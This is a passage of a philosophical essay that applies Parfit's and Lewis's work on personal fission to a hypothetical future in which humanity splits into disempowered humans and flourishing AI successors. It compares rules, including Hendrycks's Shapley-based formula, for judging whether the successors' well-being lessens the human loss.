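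Parfit answered a similar objection from the philosopher Mark Johnston by arguing that if it would matter greatly that the man was definitely dead, it should also matter that he was not definitely alive. But the man's relation to each of the resulting people contains what matters, even though no fact makes him the same person as either of them. Gunther might reply that a plant that is partly his mother's geranium is good enough for him, but on either account the division is not a disaster.

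According to Weir, Johnston thinks that identity matters in ordinary life, but that in a bizarre case like division a person can reasonably extend his self-concern to people who are not him. Weir points out that this is little help to people who want to upload their minds, because they are proposing to create the bizarre cases. The same is true of anyone who plans to create AI successors.

### One continuer at most

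Parfitian singularism is a more direct threat to Parfit's conclusion. Its supporters agree with him that identity is not what matters, but hold that at most one future person can preserve what does matter. Heidi Savage defends the view in her 2019 paper *What Matters in Survival* (not the teaching text of the same name).

Savage's argument begins with Nozick's experience machine, which supplies a person with an endless series of pleasant illusions. The person inside is psychologically continuous with the one who entered, but Savage thinks many of us would recoil from the machine because that person has stopped living a life in the world. She infers that survival requires the continuation of a "life trajectory", a path through an external environment. A trajectory includes permanent facts about a person, such as having written a certain paper. Someone who is not identical to the author cannot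 literally have written it, so Savage asks only that a successor be able to relate to the paper as the author did. He must seem to remember writing it, regard it as his own and have other people recognise him as its author. She argues that a sole successor can do this, but that two successors could at most be something like co-authors, who relate to a paper differently.

Savage also replies that the independence premise seems plausible only because identity has to depend on intrinsic relations. Once we stop asking about identity, she thinks, we can count outside facts, including the existence of a second candidate, as part of what matters.

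This works against anyone who takes the premise from the logic of identity, but the hospital example supports the premise in another way. If somebody drops the second half of the brain, the person in Jack's body can claim the paper as his alone, and on Savage's view the man keeps what matters. If nobody drops it, the man loses what matters, even though the person in Jack's body wakes up with the same memories and plans. Sharing credit for a paper is a real loss to an author, but it is hardly comparable to death. Savage anticipates the objection that such differences are merely practical and replies that, on her theory, they are part of what survival is. She also admits that her assumption about permanent properties guarantees that division fails, and defends the assumption as more basic than the idea that we can survive division. Readers who do not already share that judgement have little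 reason to accept her result.

A weaker form of singularism is more convincing. People want some things from the future that only one person can have, and division spoils them. Parfit mentions that the philosopher Peter Unger would regret the "loss of focus" that division brings. Such losses are a reason to rank branching below ordinary survival. How far below depends on how much of a good life consists of things that two people cannot share.

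### Equal value, but how much?

If branching is exactly as good as ordinary survival, both could be as valuable as people normally take survival to be, or both could be worth much less. Weir develops the second, deflationary reading in a criticism of transhumanists, who hope that people will escape ageing and death through technology, in some versions by uploading their minds or replacing their brains with artificial parts.

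Weir distinguishes two views of personal identity. On the intuitive view, identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact that seems to require something like an indivisible soul. On the revisionary view, it consists in psychological or physical continuity. Transhumanists tend to rely on the revisionary view when they argue that an upload would be the same person who was uploaded. But they also promise readers that the readers will live to enjoy a wonderful future, and Weir thinks this promise has its full appeal only on the intuitive view. If there is no deep fact, a reader can still care whether somebody later has her memories and carries out her plans. On Weir's interpretation of Parfit, though, this concern should be modest and should shrink as those connections weaken. Weir finds the idea of leaving behind digital replicas unsettling if none of them is really him.

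The philosopher Ernest Sosa resists this kind of deflation. He describes someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about square faces or having six sides. When she learns that cubes simply are six-sided solids with square faces, Sosa says, she should start to value those solids, and she has no reason to stop valuing cubes. Weir instead describes someone who prizes amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is just a violet variety of quartz. He can reasonably prize it less. Weir's comparison is better if most people think of their own survival as a deep further fact, as Parfit believed they do.

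Parfit's remarks support both readings. In *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote that we should take the importance we give to identity and give it to Relation R, which suggests that R deserves all of it. He was more guarded in 1993, when he said that if anything has this kind of significance, Relation R does. Weir quotes a later passage in which Parfit redescribes his own death as the absence of certain connections between future experiences and present ones, and comments that "my death seems to disappear". The division argument doesn't settle which reading is right, because it supports only the claim that branching is as good as ordinary survival.

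If the deflationary reading applied to humanity, the AI branch would be a smaller consolation, since continuing human memories and projects would have only modest worth. The human branch would also matter less as a continuation of humanity, and the remaining concern would be how well people and successors lived. But deflation is less persuasive for humanity than for persons. Weir finds it plausible that a nation's survival just consists in demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities. Most people would probably say something similar about humanity, and few of them think it has an indivisible soul. If they value its survival anyway, they do not value it because of the mistake that deflation is meant to correct.

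Weir also argues that people who value continuity should prefer enhancements that preserve as much of it as possible, which means changing people rather little. This applies equally to AI successors. If they flourished by becoming very different from us, their lives might be splendid, but would contain less of what we should care about according to the division argument.

### What people judge

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri tested many philosophers' assumption that our ordinary concept of a person rules out being in two places at once. Across a series of experiments, participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at the same time. The idea that the man in My Division survives as both people may therefore come more naturally to non-philosophers than Parfit supposed.

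Philosophers disagree even about cases with only one continuer. For the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter. About 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling this survival, and about 40 per cent towards calling it death. Asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, just over a quarter favoured survival and just over half favoured death. The second question is closer to the case of AI successors, because nothing of the original brain would remain.

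These answers are poor evidence about the value of branching. The survey offered a choice between survival and death, but Parfit thought a person might fail to survive and still lose nothing important. The experiments tested judgments of sameness, and a participant can say that one person is in two rooms without considering whether she would welcome this for herself. The answers do show that it is risky to appeal to what everybody finds obvious.

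### From a divided person to a divided humanity

Parfit's question about a double success is persuasive because each transplant would have succeeded on its own. The corresponding claims for humanity are that it would survive if only the human branch existed, and also if only the AI branch did. The first claim is hardly in doubt, but the second is disputed, and no actual cases support it in the way that patients with one working hemisphere support Parfit's claim. Someone who thinks that humanity ends with the last biological human will count only the human branch as a success in the future of 2200.

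My Division does not settle this dispute, since each of the resulting people has half of the original brain. Parfit acknowledged that the case leaves open whether it matters greatly that Relation R has its normal cause. He needed a separate argument for the view that any cause will do, which Speaks sets out. On this argument, the brain seems important only because it carries our psychology. If so, we have little reason to care whether our psychology continues in the normal way. The method's reliability doesn't matter either, because a patient whose risky operation has worked is no worse off for the risk.

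*Parfit on Division* objects to a related argument. Parfit took identity to be Relation R plus uniqueness, so when he removed uniqueness, Relation R was left. But someone who takes identity to be continuity of the brain plus uniqueness will be left with continuity of the brain. Likewise, people who take humanity's identity to be biological descent plus uniqueness can accept everything Parfit said about branching and still conclude that the AI branch lacks what matters.

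The human and AI branches also differ in how strongly they are connected to the original humanity, whereas the two people in My Division are exactly alike at first. The independence premise does not require equal branches. It implies that each connection keeps whatever worth it would have had alone, so a weakly connected AI branch would keep its small share of what matters even if humans were still alive. But Parfit's conclusion that the man is neither of the resulting people depends on both having an equally strong claim to be him. Soon after humanity split, the human branch would have the stronger claim, because it would include almost everyone who was alive before. On a closest-continuer view, humanity would then be the human branch, at least at first.

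The two cases also differ in who is left after the split. When the man divides, only the two people who continue him remain. Each has everything he had, and he can look forward to two lives, each related to him as his own future would be. When humanity divides, its members are still there. A teacher who is thirty when the AI branch separates has only one continuer at forty, herself. No AI successor seems to remember her childhood or intend to keep the promises she made to her sister. Humanity may have continued in two branches, but she has continued only in the one where people like her have less and less say.

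The teacher could still be glad that humanity's projects were prospering elsewhere, and that gives her a reason to care about the AI branch. The man has a different reason to care about the people in Jack's and Bill's bodies, which comes from his relation to his own future. Parfit's argument extends that reason to cases where a person's future branches, but it does not make the AI successors' future the teacher's own.

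Finally, Parfit could treat the costs of rivalry as small because two people can live mostly separate lives. They may both want to write the same book, but each can have a home, friends and a say in his own affairs. Humanity's branches, however, would share one planet and, to a large extent, one set of institutions. In the 2200 scenario, the AI branch has nearly all the control over those institutions. The independence premise doesn't rule out this kind of loss, because it concerns the worth of the connection to a branch, not the quality of that branch's life.

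Parfit imagined one case of division that turns into a contest. A man has an unpleasant duty but wants to elope with someone who wants only one companion. He divides, and the two resulting people compete to be the one who elopes. The loser, Parfit wrote, might then grudgingly do the duty. This solves the man's problem in the sense that he has both eloped and done his duty, but one of the two people who continue him had to do the duty and did not get to elope.

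## Judging a split in which one branch fares badly

The loser in that contest lives on, but Parfit also described a split in which one of the two people dies within days. He thought that even this prospect was about as good as ordinary survival. If he was right, a split need not be bad just because one branch fares badly, and the powerless humans of 2200 might take some comfort from how well their successors are doing.

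### The man who stays on Earth

Parfit's story in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, begins with a machine that sends people to Mars. A man presses a green button and loses consciousness. A Scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the record to Mars by radio. There a Replicator builds a matching body out of new matter, including the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. The person who wakes on Mars, his Replica, seems to remember pressing the button. The man travels this way for several years.

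One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a New Scanner now records travellers without destroying them, and that if he waits an hour he can talk to himself on Mars. Then a man in a white coat tells him that the New Scanner seems to damage the hearts of the people it scans. He will be healthy on Mars, but on Earth he should expect his heart to fail within a few days.

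In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a man on Earth is on the Branch Line, which is about to end, while the Main Line continues on Mars through his Replica for another forty years. The Replica appears on a screen and tries to console him. The Replica loves the man's wife and will look after the children with her. He will also finish the man's book, since he has all the drafts and the same intentions. The man recently offered similar thoughts to a dying friend, and now discovers how little they help.

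Parfit argued that the man's relation to his Replica contains almost everything that matters, though it is natural to think that the man's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death. The Replica feels nothing when the man pinches himself, and will feel nothing when the man's heart fails. But Parfit already regarded an ordinary trip as about as good as survival, and he found it hard to believe that a brief overlap between the two lives could make much difference. The man gets everything that an ordinary traveller gets, plus a few more days on Earth.

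### A sleeping pill and an exam

Parfit supported this conclusion with two comparisons. The first is with a type of sleeping pill he had taken. Someone who takes it stays awake for about an hour but remembers nothing of the second half the next day. During that half hour he is on a psychological branch line, because nobody will later remember his thoughts or carry out his intentions. If he suddenly sees how to solve a practical problem, he has to write himself a letter, as he would to another person. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

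The person who wakes up the next morning is continuous with the pill-taker as he was before the last half-hour, just as the Replica is continuous with the man as he was when he pressed the button. Few people would fear falling asleep after taking the pill, so being on a psychological branch line does not seem terrible in itself.

The pill does not produce two lives at the same time, so Parfit also returned to his imagined physics exam. While the candidate's mind is divided, he is unaware in each stream of consciousness of what he is thinking in the other. The man on Earth can think of his Replica in the same way, as a second stream of his own that he cannot feel. In Parfit's opinion, there is no deeper fact about identity, so thinking this way could not be a factual mistake.

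In the Branch-Line Case, the man on Earth will die, and nobody will remember his last days. Neither comparison involves a death. The pill-taker's own brain wakes up in the morning, so almost any theory of identity implies that he survives and has only forgotten half an hour. The exam candidate reunites his mind and then remembers both calculations. Parfit could answer that it does not matter whether the same brain continues, and that a few days of lost memories matter little. That is a fair reply if one already accepts his view of ordinary teletransportation. But it will not persuade someone who thinks the brain matters, because the brain survives in both comparisons and not in the Branch-Line Case.

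Parfit admitted that his view is especially hard to believe here. Before the man presses the button, he can look ahead to forty years on Mars. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back to the moment when he pressed it, and then forward along the other line. Parfit thought anyone would find this difficult, so he did not consider the difficulty a sufficient argument against his view.

Parfit conceded more about long overlaps. Suppose the Replica was created forty years ago and has lived his own life since. Parfit agreed that if the original man is now about to die, his relation to this Replica is better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". This concession is sensible, because the dying man has forty years of friendships, work and memories that the Replica does not share and that will end with him. After an overlap of ten minutes, he would lose almost nothing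 of this kind. How much the Replica can console him therefore depends on how long ago they separated.

### The wrong person

Parfit had earlier debated unequal branches with David Lewis, who wanted to show that identity and Relation R are both what matters in survival. On Lewis's view, two people, C₁ and C₂, exist all along. Before the split they share a stage, S. Afterwards C₁ has the stage S₁, and C₂ has the stage S₂. Relation R holds between S and S₁, which are both stages of C₁, and between S and S₂, which are both stages of C₂. Because Relation R thus holds only between stages of the same person, Lewis concluded that it always coincides with identity.

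In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit replied by considering the split from C₁'s side. C₁'s present stage, S, is R-related to S₂. If Relation R is what matters, then S₂ gives C₁ what matters in his own survival. But if identity is what matters, S₂ can do this only by being a stage of C₁, and it is a stage of C₂. Parfit asked, "But isn't this the wrong person?" C₁ and C₂ share a stage, which is a peculiarly close relation, but it does not make them the same person.

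Suppose two bus routes share a street, and at its end the number 1 turns inland while the number 2 goes on to the sea. Every stop on the street is on the same route as the seaside terminus, because the number 2 serves both, but a passenger on the number 1 will not get to the sea. Similarly, Lewis had shown that any two stages linked by Relation R are both stages of at least one person. Parfit pointed out that Lewis needed a stronger claim, that any stage linked to one of a person's stages is also a stage of that person.

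### Let us survive

Lewis (1983) made the objection more vivid in his reply, *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, by supposing that C₁ dies soon after the split while C₂ lives for many years. He granted that if C₁ had wanted his own long survival, he would not have got what he wanted, but denied that C₁ could have had exactly this desire. Before the split, the stage that C₁ and C₂ share does the thinking for both of them, so a single thought cannot be a self-interested wish on C₁'s part and merely a kind wish on C₂'s, or the reverse. The closest they can come to the ordinary desire to survive is the plural desire "let us survive".

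Lewis then distinguished a weak plural wish, "Let at least one of us survive", from a strong one, "Let all of us survive". C₂'s long life fulfils the weak wish, which C₁ shared, so on this reading C₁ got what he wanted although he died young. C₁'s death defeats the strong wish. Lewis's attempt to reconcile identity with Relation R therefore works only if the weak wish is the main one.

He argued that it is. C₁ and C₂ share all their wishes before the split, so if they mainly had the strong wish, its failure would be as much a failure for C₂ as for C₁. But C₂ lives for many years and clearly seems to have what people ordinarily want from survival.

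This is right about C₂, but it seems fairly clear that C₁, as he lies dying, does not have what people ordinarily want from survival. A wish that the two share must be satisfied for both or for neither. The weak wish fits our judgement about C₂ and conflicts with the natural judgement about C₁, while the strong wish does the opposite. If their situations after the split are as different as they look, neither plural wish fits both. Someone who agrees with Parfit about the Branch-Line Case will say that C₁ has lost very little, but that is the point in dispute.

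Lewis also tested the weak wish with a form of survival insurance from *Beyond Rejection*, a novel by Justin Leiber. Technicians record your mind from time to time, and if an accident kills you, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treated the moment of recording as a split into two people, one who dies in the accident and one who wakes up later in the new body. He thought that if you would be fairly satisfied with this insurance, or if only the change of body bothered you, your desire to survive is mainly the weak one.

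The answer may depend on when someone asks the question. Imagine a climber who has her mind recorded on Monday and falls from a cliff on Friday. On Monday she may be delighted to have this backup. As she falls, knowing that someone will soon wake up with her memories up to Monday may well comfort her, especially if she has small children. But many people in her position would still feel that they were about to die. The weak wish describes her attitude on Monday much better than her attitude on Friday.

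Finally, Lewis considered a split that nobody expects. Beforehand, the two people share the simple thought "let me survive". He held that this wish cannot come true as it stands, because it falsely assumes that there is only one person. But C₂ does get the survival he wanted. Lewis inferred that C₁ and C₂, and the rest of us, must also have the weak plural wish. We seldom think about it, just as we seldom think about our desire to avoid some torture too fiendish to imagine.

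### What people could wish for humanity

Applied to humanity, Lewis's view implies that two humanities already exist today and will share all their stages until an AI branch separates. Parfit illustrated how strange this kind of claim is by comparing it to the claim that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. But the two wishes are useful without the rest of the view. People today could hope that at least one branch of humanity survives, or that every branch does.

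The future of 2200 fulfils both wishes as Lewis worded them, because humans and AI successors are both alive. Those wishes concern only survival, so they leave out what the humans have lost. But people mostly want to survive because of the lives they hope to lead. If we include this, the weak wish becomes that at least one branch continues humanity and flourishes, and the strong wish becomes that every branch does both. The AI branch is enough to fulfil the weak wish completely. The strong wish is only partly fulfilled, because both branches continue humanity but the human branch has lost its say over its own future.

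The weak wish would also be fulfilled just as completely if the humans had kept their power, or if they had all died and only the successors remained. Few people think that these futures are equally good for humanity. Someone who prefers the first to the second must care about something that the weak wish leaves out, such as what happens to the humans.

Lewis's reply is also hard to apply to humanity. He thought that C₁ could not wish for his own survival in particular because C₁ and C₂ share one mind before the split. Parfit had noted that we could still name C₁ in advance, for instance by stipulating that he is the one who will wake up in the left-hand bed. Lewis could answer that a thought shared by two people still could not favour the person in that bed out of self-interest. But a teacher who is alive before the AI branch separates does not share her mind with any AI successor. She knows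 that she and her children will be in the human branch, and she can wish that they will keep some control over their lives.

A plural wish makes more sense when people act together on behalf of humanity. An international assembly deciding whether to create successors might adopt the weak wish as its aim, and try above all to ensure that something of humanity lasted. But the assembly's members and the people they represented would all be human. If the members gave up the human branch's influence to secure the AI branch's future, they would fulfil the assembly's aim but sacrifice what many of those people wanted for themselves.

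If people lost power gradually, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, they might not notice any split. Someone who hopes today that humanity will survive has probably never imagined it in two branches. Lewis would presumably credit her with a weak background wish, but she might have been thinking of people like herself and their descendants. We can't tell which from her words, so we would have to describe the future of 2200 to her and ask whether it was what she had hoped for.

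### Before the split and after it

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes imaginary beings who reproduce by dividing, and they show why time makes a difference. The first, Eve, divides into Secunda and Tertia, who divide in turn, forming a branching tree. Parfit calls everyone further down the tree a descendant self of Eve, and calls Eve an ancestral self of theirs. Tertia has descendant selves only in her own half of the tree. She and Secunda both continue Eve, but neither continues the other.

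The people who live before humanity divides are in something like Eve's position, because later projects, memories and character traits in both branches can descend from theirs. The people of the human branch are in Tertia's position. A woman born into that branch in 2150 may have no forward connection to the AI branch, because none of the successors seems to remember her life or to have inherited her intentions. They have much in common with her, since both draw on the humanity of an earlier time, but this makes them more like her cousins than her descendants.

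The successors might read the woman's books and follow her advice, but Parfit distinguished this kind of influence from the connections within a life. He observed that after his death his thoughts would still influence other people's, and some people would act on his advice, but death would break the more direct relations between his experiences. The successors could have a closer link with the woman if they kept taking over people's memories and plans long after the split. In effect, new AI branches would then keep separating from the human branch. Otherwise, the AI branch would continue humanity as it was in the year they separated, and would know later humans only as neighbours.

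A fair judgement made before the split would consider both branches. When Parfit asked which relation justifies concern about one's own future, he asked both how he should want to be related to a future person whose life will be worth living and how he should want not to be related to one whose life will be much worse than nothing. Relation R gives a reason to look forward to good things and to dread bad ones. A man who knew about the New Scanner's fault could look forward to forty years on Mars, but he would also have reason to fear a heart attack. Likewise, people deciding whether to create AI successors have reason to welcome the successors' achievements and to fear the loss of human influence.

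After the split, the woman born in 2150 can look forward only to the human branch's future as a continuation of her own life and plans. The man on Earth can remember pressing the button, when both branches lay ahead of him. If the split happened in 2100, the woman never had both branches ahead of her. To do what Parfit asks of the dying man, she would have to trace her concern back to the split, fifty years before her birth, and then forward into lives that have never been connected with hers. People who were adults in 2100 could do a little better, but by 2140 they would be in the position of the man whose Replica has lived separately for forty years, and even Parfit did not regard that as nearly as good as ordinary survival.

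People before and after the split can therefore disagree about the same future without either being mistaken. A scientist in 2090 might reasonably say that the AI branch continues everything she worked for. Her great-granddaughter could accept this and reply that it doesn't continue anything she has done herself.

### Whether Relation R crosses between branches

All this assumes that Relation R runs down each branch but not between branches. Seibt, in *Fission, sameness, and survival*, argues that Parfit's own specifications imply that it does run between branches. She calls the result "interbranch survival". Parfit's definition of continuity does not restrict the direction of its overlapping chains, so at first sight a chain could lead from the man on Earth back to the man who pressed the button, and from there forwards to the Replica on Mars.

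Parfit rejected chains of this type. The philosopher Anthony Brueckner had objected that continuity is transitive, so if A is continuous with B, and B with C, then A is continuous with C. The two people who result from My Division would then be continuous with each other. Parfit answered that continuity is transitive only in one direction in time, so a chain that goes back to the original man and then forward again does not count. This restriction is natural enough, since being a descendant works the same way. If Parfit is entitled to it, such chains cannot establish interbranch survival.

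Seibt thinks that interbranch survival leaves Parfit with three bad options. Either his notion of personal identity is circular, or Relation R does not capture what common sense means by survival, or talk of persons branching has no content. My Division can illustrate how this problem might arise. The two resulting people might one day play tennis as strangers, yet if Relation R holds between them, each apparently survives in the other, and few people would call that survival. Parfit could avoid this by counting only links within one person's life, but that would be circular, because he uses Relation R to explain what makes a life one person's. If he also counts links between branches, it becomes unclear what distinguishes two branches from a single life.

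The charge of circularity was already a problem for Parfit's psychological criterion of identity. The criterion at first required that no *different person* was also continuous with the original, which seems to presuppose an account of when people are different. Parfit later required instead that continuity had not taken a branching form. If Seibt is right that talk of branching may have no content, this revision is also in doubt.

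Seibt thinks that Parfit's argument fails to separate survival from identity, but that it can be used to separate sameness from numerical identity. She thinks this second distinction should have similar implications for ethics.

Interbranch survival would not console the people of 2200 much. They would be R-related to the AI successors who live beside them, so the successors' flourishing would be more than the good fortune of neighbours. But if Relation R holds between any two people with a common origin, however long ago they separated and however little they now share, it is doubtful that the relation contains what matters. One of the tennis players, for example, would hardly accept a life without freedom because the other, now a stranger, was free.

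If Parfit's restriction holds, however, the humans born after the split have no continuity with the AI branch. The restriction also affects his own verdict on the Branch-Line Case, because the man on Earth is no longer continuous with his Replica. Parfit called it "slightly inconvenient" that the Replica continues the man as he was that morning. He could treat this as minor because the man had changed so little since then, but several generations of separate history would be harder to dismiss.

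### A weak branch that lives on

Unlike the man on Earth, the human branch of 2200 does not die, which is an advantage as far as survival is concerned. The man will be dead within the week, and only his Replica can continue his life after that. The humans of 2200 continue humanity themselves, and would do so even if every AI successor failed. Someone who doubts that AI successors can continue humanity therefore has much less reason to fear the future of 2200 than one in which only the successors are left.

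However, the difference mostly weakens the argument that disempowerment matters less. To see why, suppose we change Parfit's story so that the New Scanner leaves the man's heart unharmed, but the law gives his house, savings and job to his Replica. The man lives on Earth for another forty years under guardians who feed him well and treat him kindly, but who decide where he lives, how he spends his time and whom he may work for. His Replica has a splendid life on Mars.

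In Parfit's original case, the man had only a few days left, so he lost little by focusing on his replica on Mars. In this version, he has forty years left. He may be pleased that his replica will finish his book and be a father to his children. But he is as closely related to himself next year as anyone is to their own future self, so by every standard Parfit uses, he has full reason to care how that year goes. If he asks his guardians for more freedom, his replica's freedom would be a poor reason to refuse.

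The harm also grows the longer the human branch survives. Unlike the man's heart attack, which happens once, disempowerment affects everyone born into that branch for as long as it lasts. Each generation is also further from the split and has less in common with the successors, so their flourishing becomes a weaker consolation.

The independence premise leads to the same conclusion. If a second branch cannot make a person's relation to a good future matter less, it cannot make their relation to a bad one matter less either. An AI branch therefore doesn't weaken the human branch's relation to its own future, and the members of the human branch have as much reason to mind losing their influence as they would if there were no AI branch. Someone could still propose judging the split as a whole by its better branch, but that would be a separate rule about how to combine the two and would need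 its own defence.

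## Weighing two branches together, with numbers

Whether AI successors make human disempowerment matter less depends on the rule used to combine the two branches into a single verdict. Judging the split by its better branch is one such rule, and a small example makes it easier to compare with others.

Suppose the pattern of present-day humanity, meaning everything its later branches could inherit, has ten equally important parts, which might include science, music, and growing up in a human body. After the split, the human branch carries all ten parts and the AI branch carries five, so their connectedness to the earlier humanity is 1 and 0.5 respectively. A well-being of zero means a future that is neither good nor bad for those who live in it. The human branch has a well-being of 10 if it flourishes and 2 if it is disempowered, and the AI branch has a well-being of 100.

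These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows how to divide humanity's pattern into equal parts, or how to compare a person's well-being with an AI system's. The example also treats each lineage as one carrier with one level of well-being, although each contains billions of individuals. The example can still show which features of a rule make the loss from disempowerment larger or smaller.

The table applies five rules to the example. In each pair of totals, the first is the score if humans flourish and the second is the score if they lose their power.

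| Rule | Totals without the AI branch | Loss | Totals with the AI branch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the branches, weighted by connectedness | 10, 2 | 8 | 60, 52 | 8 |
| Count only the best branch | 10, 2 | 8 | 50, 50 | 0 |
| Count only the closest continuer | 10, 2 | 8 | 10, 2 | 8 |
| Take the square root of the weighted sum | 3.162, 1.414 | 1.75 | 7.746, 7.211 | 0.53 |
| Divide the credit for shared parts | 10, 2 | 8 | 32.5, 26.5 | 6 |

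Under each rule, the AI branch makes disempowerment matter less if the loss is smaller with the branch than without it. The square root changes the scale, so the losses in that row can be compared only with each other.

### A larger total and the same loss

Adding the two branches gives the future of 2200 a score of 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 100 = 52, while a future in which humans flourish and AI successors never exist scores 10. Someone who adds could therefore much prefer the future of 2200. But if humans had kept their influence alongside the successors, the total would have been 60. Disempowerment lowers the total by 8, the same as in a world without successors.

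If a farmer loses a crop worth £8,000 in a year when his neighbour's orchard earns £50,000, the neighbour's gain outweighs the farmer's loss, but the farmer has still lost £8,000. Similarly, the well-being of AI successors can outweigh humans' loss without reducing it.

The difference affects what people have reason to do. Suppose somebody in 2150 finds a way to give humans their influence back without holding the successors back. If the successors' gains outweigh the human loss but don't make it matter less, this plan is worth 8, as much as it would be if there were no successors. If the gains do make the loss matter less, the plan is worth less than 8.

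People could also dispute whether the AI branch's 50 points should count as a gain. Person-affecting views in ethics judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, and many versions give little or no weight to creating new happy ones. People who hold such views need to know whether the successors are new beings or existing ones who have continued in another form. Thornley points out in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that, on these views, our obligations can depend on how we answer questions of personal identity. But if we left the AI branch out for this reason, the human loss would still be 8.

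### Counting a single branch

The best-branch rule puts the weak wish, that at least one branch should flourish, into numbers. The AI branch's weighted score of 50 is higher than anything the human branch can reach, so nothing that happens to the humans affects the total. It would stay at 50 even if human well-being fell to −1,000. But if the successors' well-being were only 15, their weighted score would be 7.5, and disempowerment would lower the total from 10 to 7.5.

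A supporter of the rule could quote Parfit, who wrote that what fundamentally matters is whether he will be R-related to at least one future person, and that it is relatively trivial whether he will also be R-related to somebody else. But he was discussing identity, not comparing two futures with the same two people, one of whom fares much worse in the second future.

A rule adapted from Nozick's closest-continuer view counts only the human branch at first, because its connectedness is 1 and the AI branch's is 0.5. The loss is therefore 8 with or without successors. But disempowerment could itself end this protection for humans. Suppose that after several powerless generations they carry only four of the ten parts, because AI systems now do the science, run the courts and write most of the music. The AI branch, with five parts, would then be the closest continuer, and the human loss would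 no longer count.

### Dividing the credit for what the branches share

The last rule in the table is based on a theory that Hendrycks (2026) sets out in *Eigenism*. He asks what an AI system has reason to care about if engineers can copy, pause or merge it, and then extends his answer to people and communities. In his theory, an agent judges an outcome by this sum:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the well-being of individual i, and c(i) is how strongly i is connected to the agent's pattern, which includes the agent's relationships, roles and character traits. The result is egoism if c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if c is the same for everyone.

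Hendrycks argues for something in between. In his estimates for a typical person, connectedness is 0.577 for the person himself, 0.093 for his spouse, 0.085 for an only child and less than a trillionth for a foreign stranger. He says these figures are illustrative and rest partly on informed guesses. He also uses "connectedness" more broadly than Parfit, since he applies it to a man's wife, who does not continue his mental life as he himself will tomorrow.

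Counting everything that two AI systems have in common would make almost any pair look close, because most of them know English and basic arithmetic. Hendrycks therefore uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out the credit for a joint result. Each individual gets credit for what it adds beyond what the others already supply. If the pattern u consists of independent parts, the formula is fairly simple:

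c(i) = (1 / H(u)) × Σ H(X) / n(X)

The sum covers every part X of the pattern that i carries. H(X) is the amount of information in that part, H(u) is the amount in the whole pattern, and n(X) is the number of active individuals that carry X. In our example, each part makes up a tenth of the pattern. The human branch gets full credit for the five parts that only it carries and half credit for the five it shares, so its connectedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The AI branch gets the other half of the credit for the shared parts, so its connectedness is 0.25. The total is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5 if humans flourish and 26.5 if they do not.

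Hendrycks illustrates the idea with the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. The play survives if someone shreds 999 of them, but not if they shred the last one too. He thinks deleting identical copies of an AI system similarly does little harm, though it becomes more serious once the copies have had separate conversations and formed separate memories.

He also argues that dividing credit stops us from having to welcome humanity's replacement, which he thinks could come about through economic forces that gradually erode human influence. His example compares a billion deeply fulfilled humans with a hundred trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living. If we simply add up well-being, a large enough number of AI systems will always win. But suppose that M such newcomers join a community of N happy members, and share with them only generic things such as language and common knowledge.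 If I is the amount of generic information, the newcomers change the total by about:

ΔS = M / (N + M) × I / H(u) × (w_low − w_high)

The first fraction can never exceed 1, however large M becomes, so a large population alone cannot make up for poor lives. The whole expression is negative because the newcomers take some of the credit for the generic parts away from much happier people.

This argument works against barely happy newcomers, but in our example the successors are much happier than the humans. The last bracket becomes 100 − 10, and the arrival of the AI branch raises the total from 10 to 32.5. If the humans then die out, the AI branch is the only carrier of the five shared parts and gets full credit for them, so the total rises again, to 0.5 × 100 = 50. The formula ranks human extinction above a future in which both branches flourish. Plain adding ranks them the other way, giving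 60 if both branches flourish and 50 if only the successors survive.

The problem arises because the credit of a lost carrier passes to the remaining ones, which is also why the last copy of *Hamlet* is so precious. We could fix each branch's share at the time of the split, so that the AI branch alone would score only 25. But then the last copy of the play would be worth no more than each copy was when there were a thousand.

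Hendrycks has other reasons to oppose replacement. He regards public officials as trustees for the existing community, and thinks AI systems should enter society gradually, through particular roles and relationships. Those reasons may well be good, but they do not follow from the formula, which he presents as a starting point that others may improve.

### Why flourishing makes no difference to the discount

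Only the best-branch rule, the square root and dividing credit make the human loss smaller. Dividing credit lowers the human branch's weight from 1 to 0.75, so a fall of 8 counts as 6. The AI branch's well-being doesn't affect this. If the successors were miserable, with a well-being of −100, the total would fall from −17.5 to −23.5, which is still a loss of 6.

The discount depends on how much the branches share. If the AI branch carries a fraction *s* of the human branch's ten parts, the loss is 8 × (1 − *s*/2), which is 8 if they share nothing and 4 if they share everything. Successors in constant pain would therefore reduce the loss as much as happy ones who knew the same science and songs. Successors without any experience would presumably not reduce it at all, because Hendrycks says that a close AI companion, which he includes in his estimates, would have zero connectedness if it were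 not sentient. His rule thus does not support the idea that disempowerment matters less because the successors are *flourishing*.

The discount also depends on treating each lineage as one carrier, but Hendrycks's formula counts individuals. Suppose there are ten billion humans and a hundred billion successors, and each carries every part their branch has. Humans get only one eleventh of the credit for the shared parts. Their combined connectedness is about 0.545, so their loss counts as about 4.4. If the number of successors grew to a trillion, the humans' loss would count as little more than 4, even though nothing had changed for any human.

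It is hard to see why sharing should have this effect on a loss of well-being. If the successors also know an old song that a girl in the human branch loves, the song is less likely to disappear. But if the authorities won't let her choose where to live, that is just as bad for her whether or not anyone else knows the song. Hendrycks notes that the penalty for redundancy is not essential to his theory. Without it, his sum becomes the first rule in the table, and the loss is 8 again.

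### Turning the independence premise on the human branch

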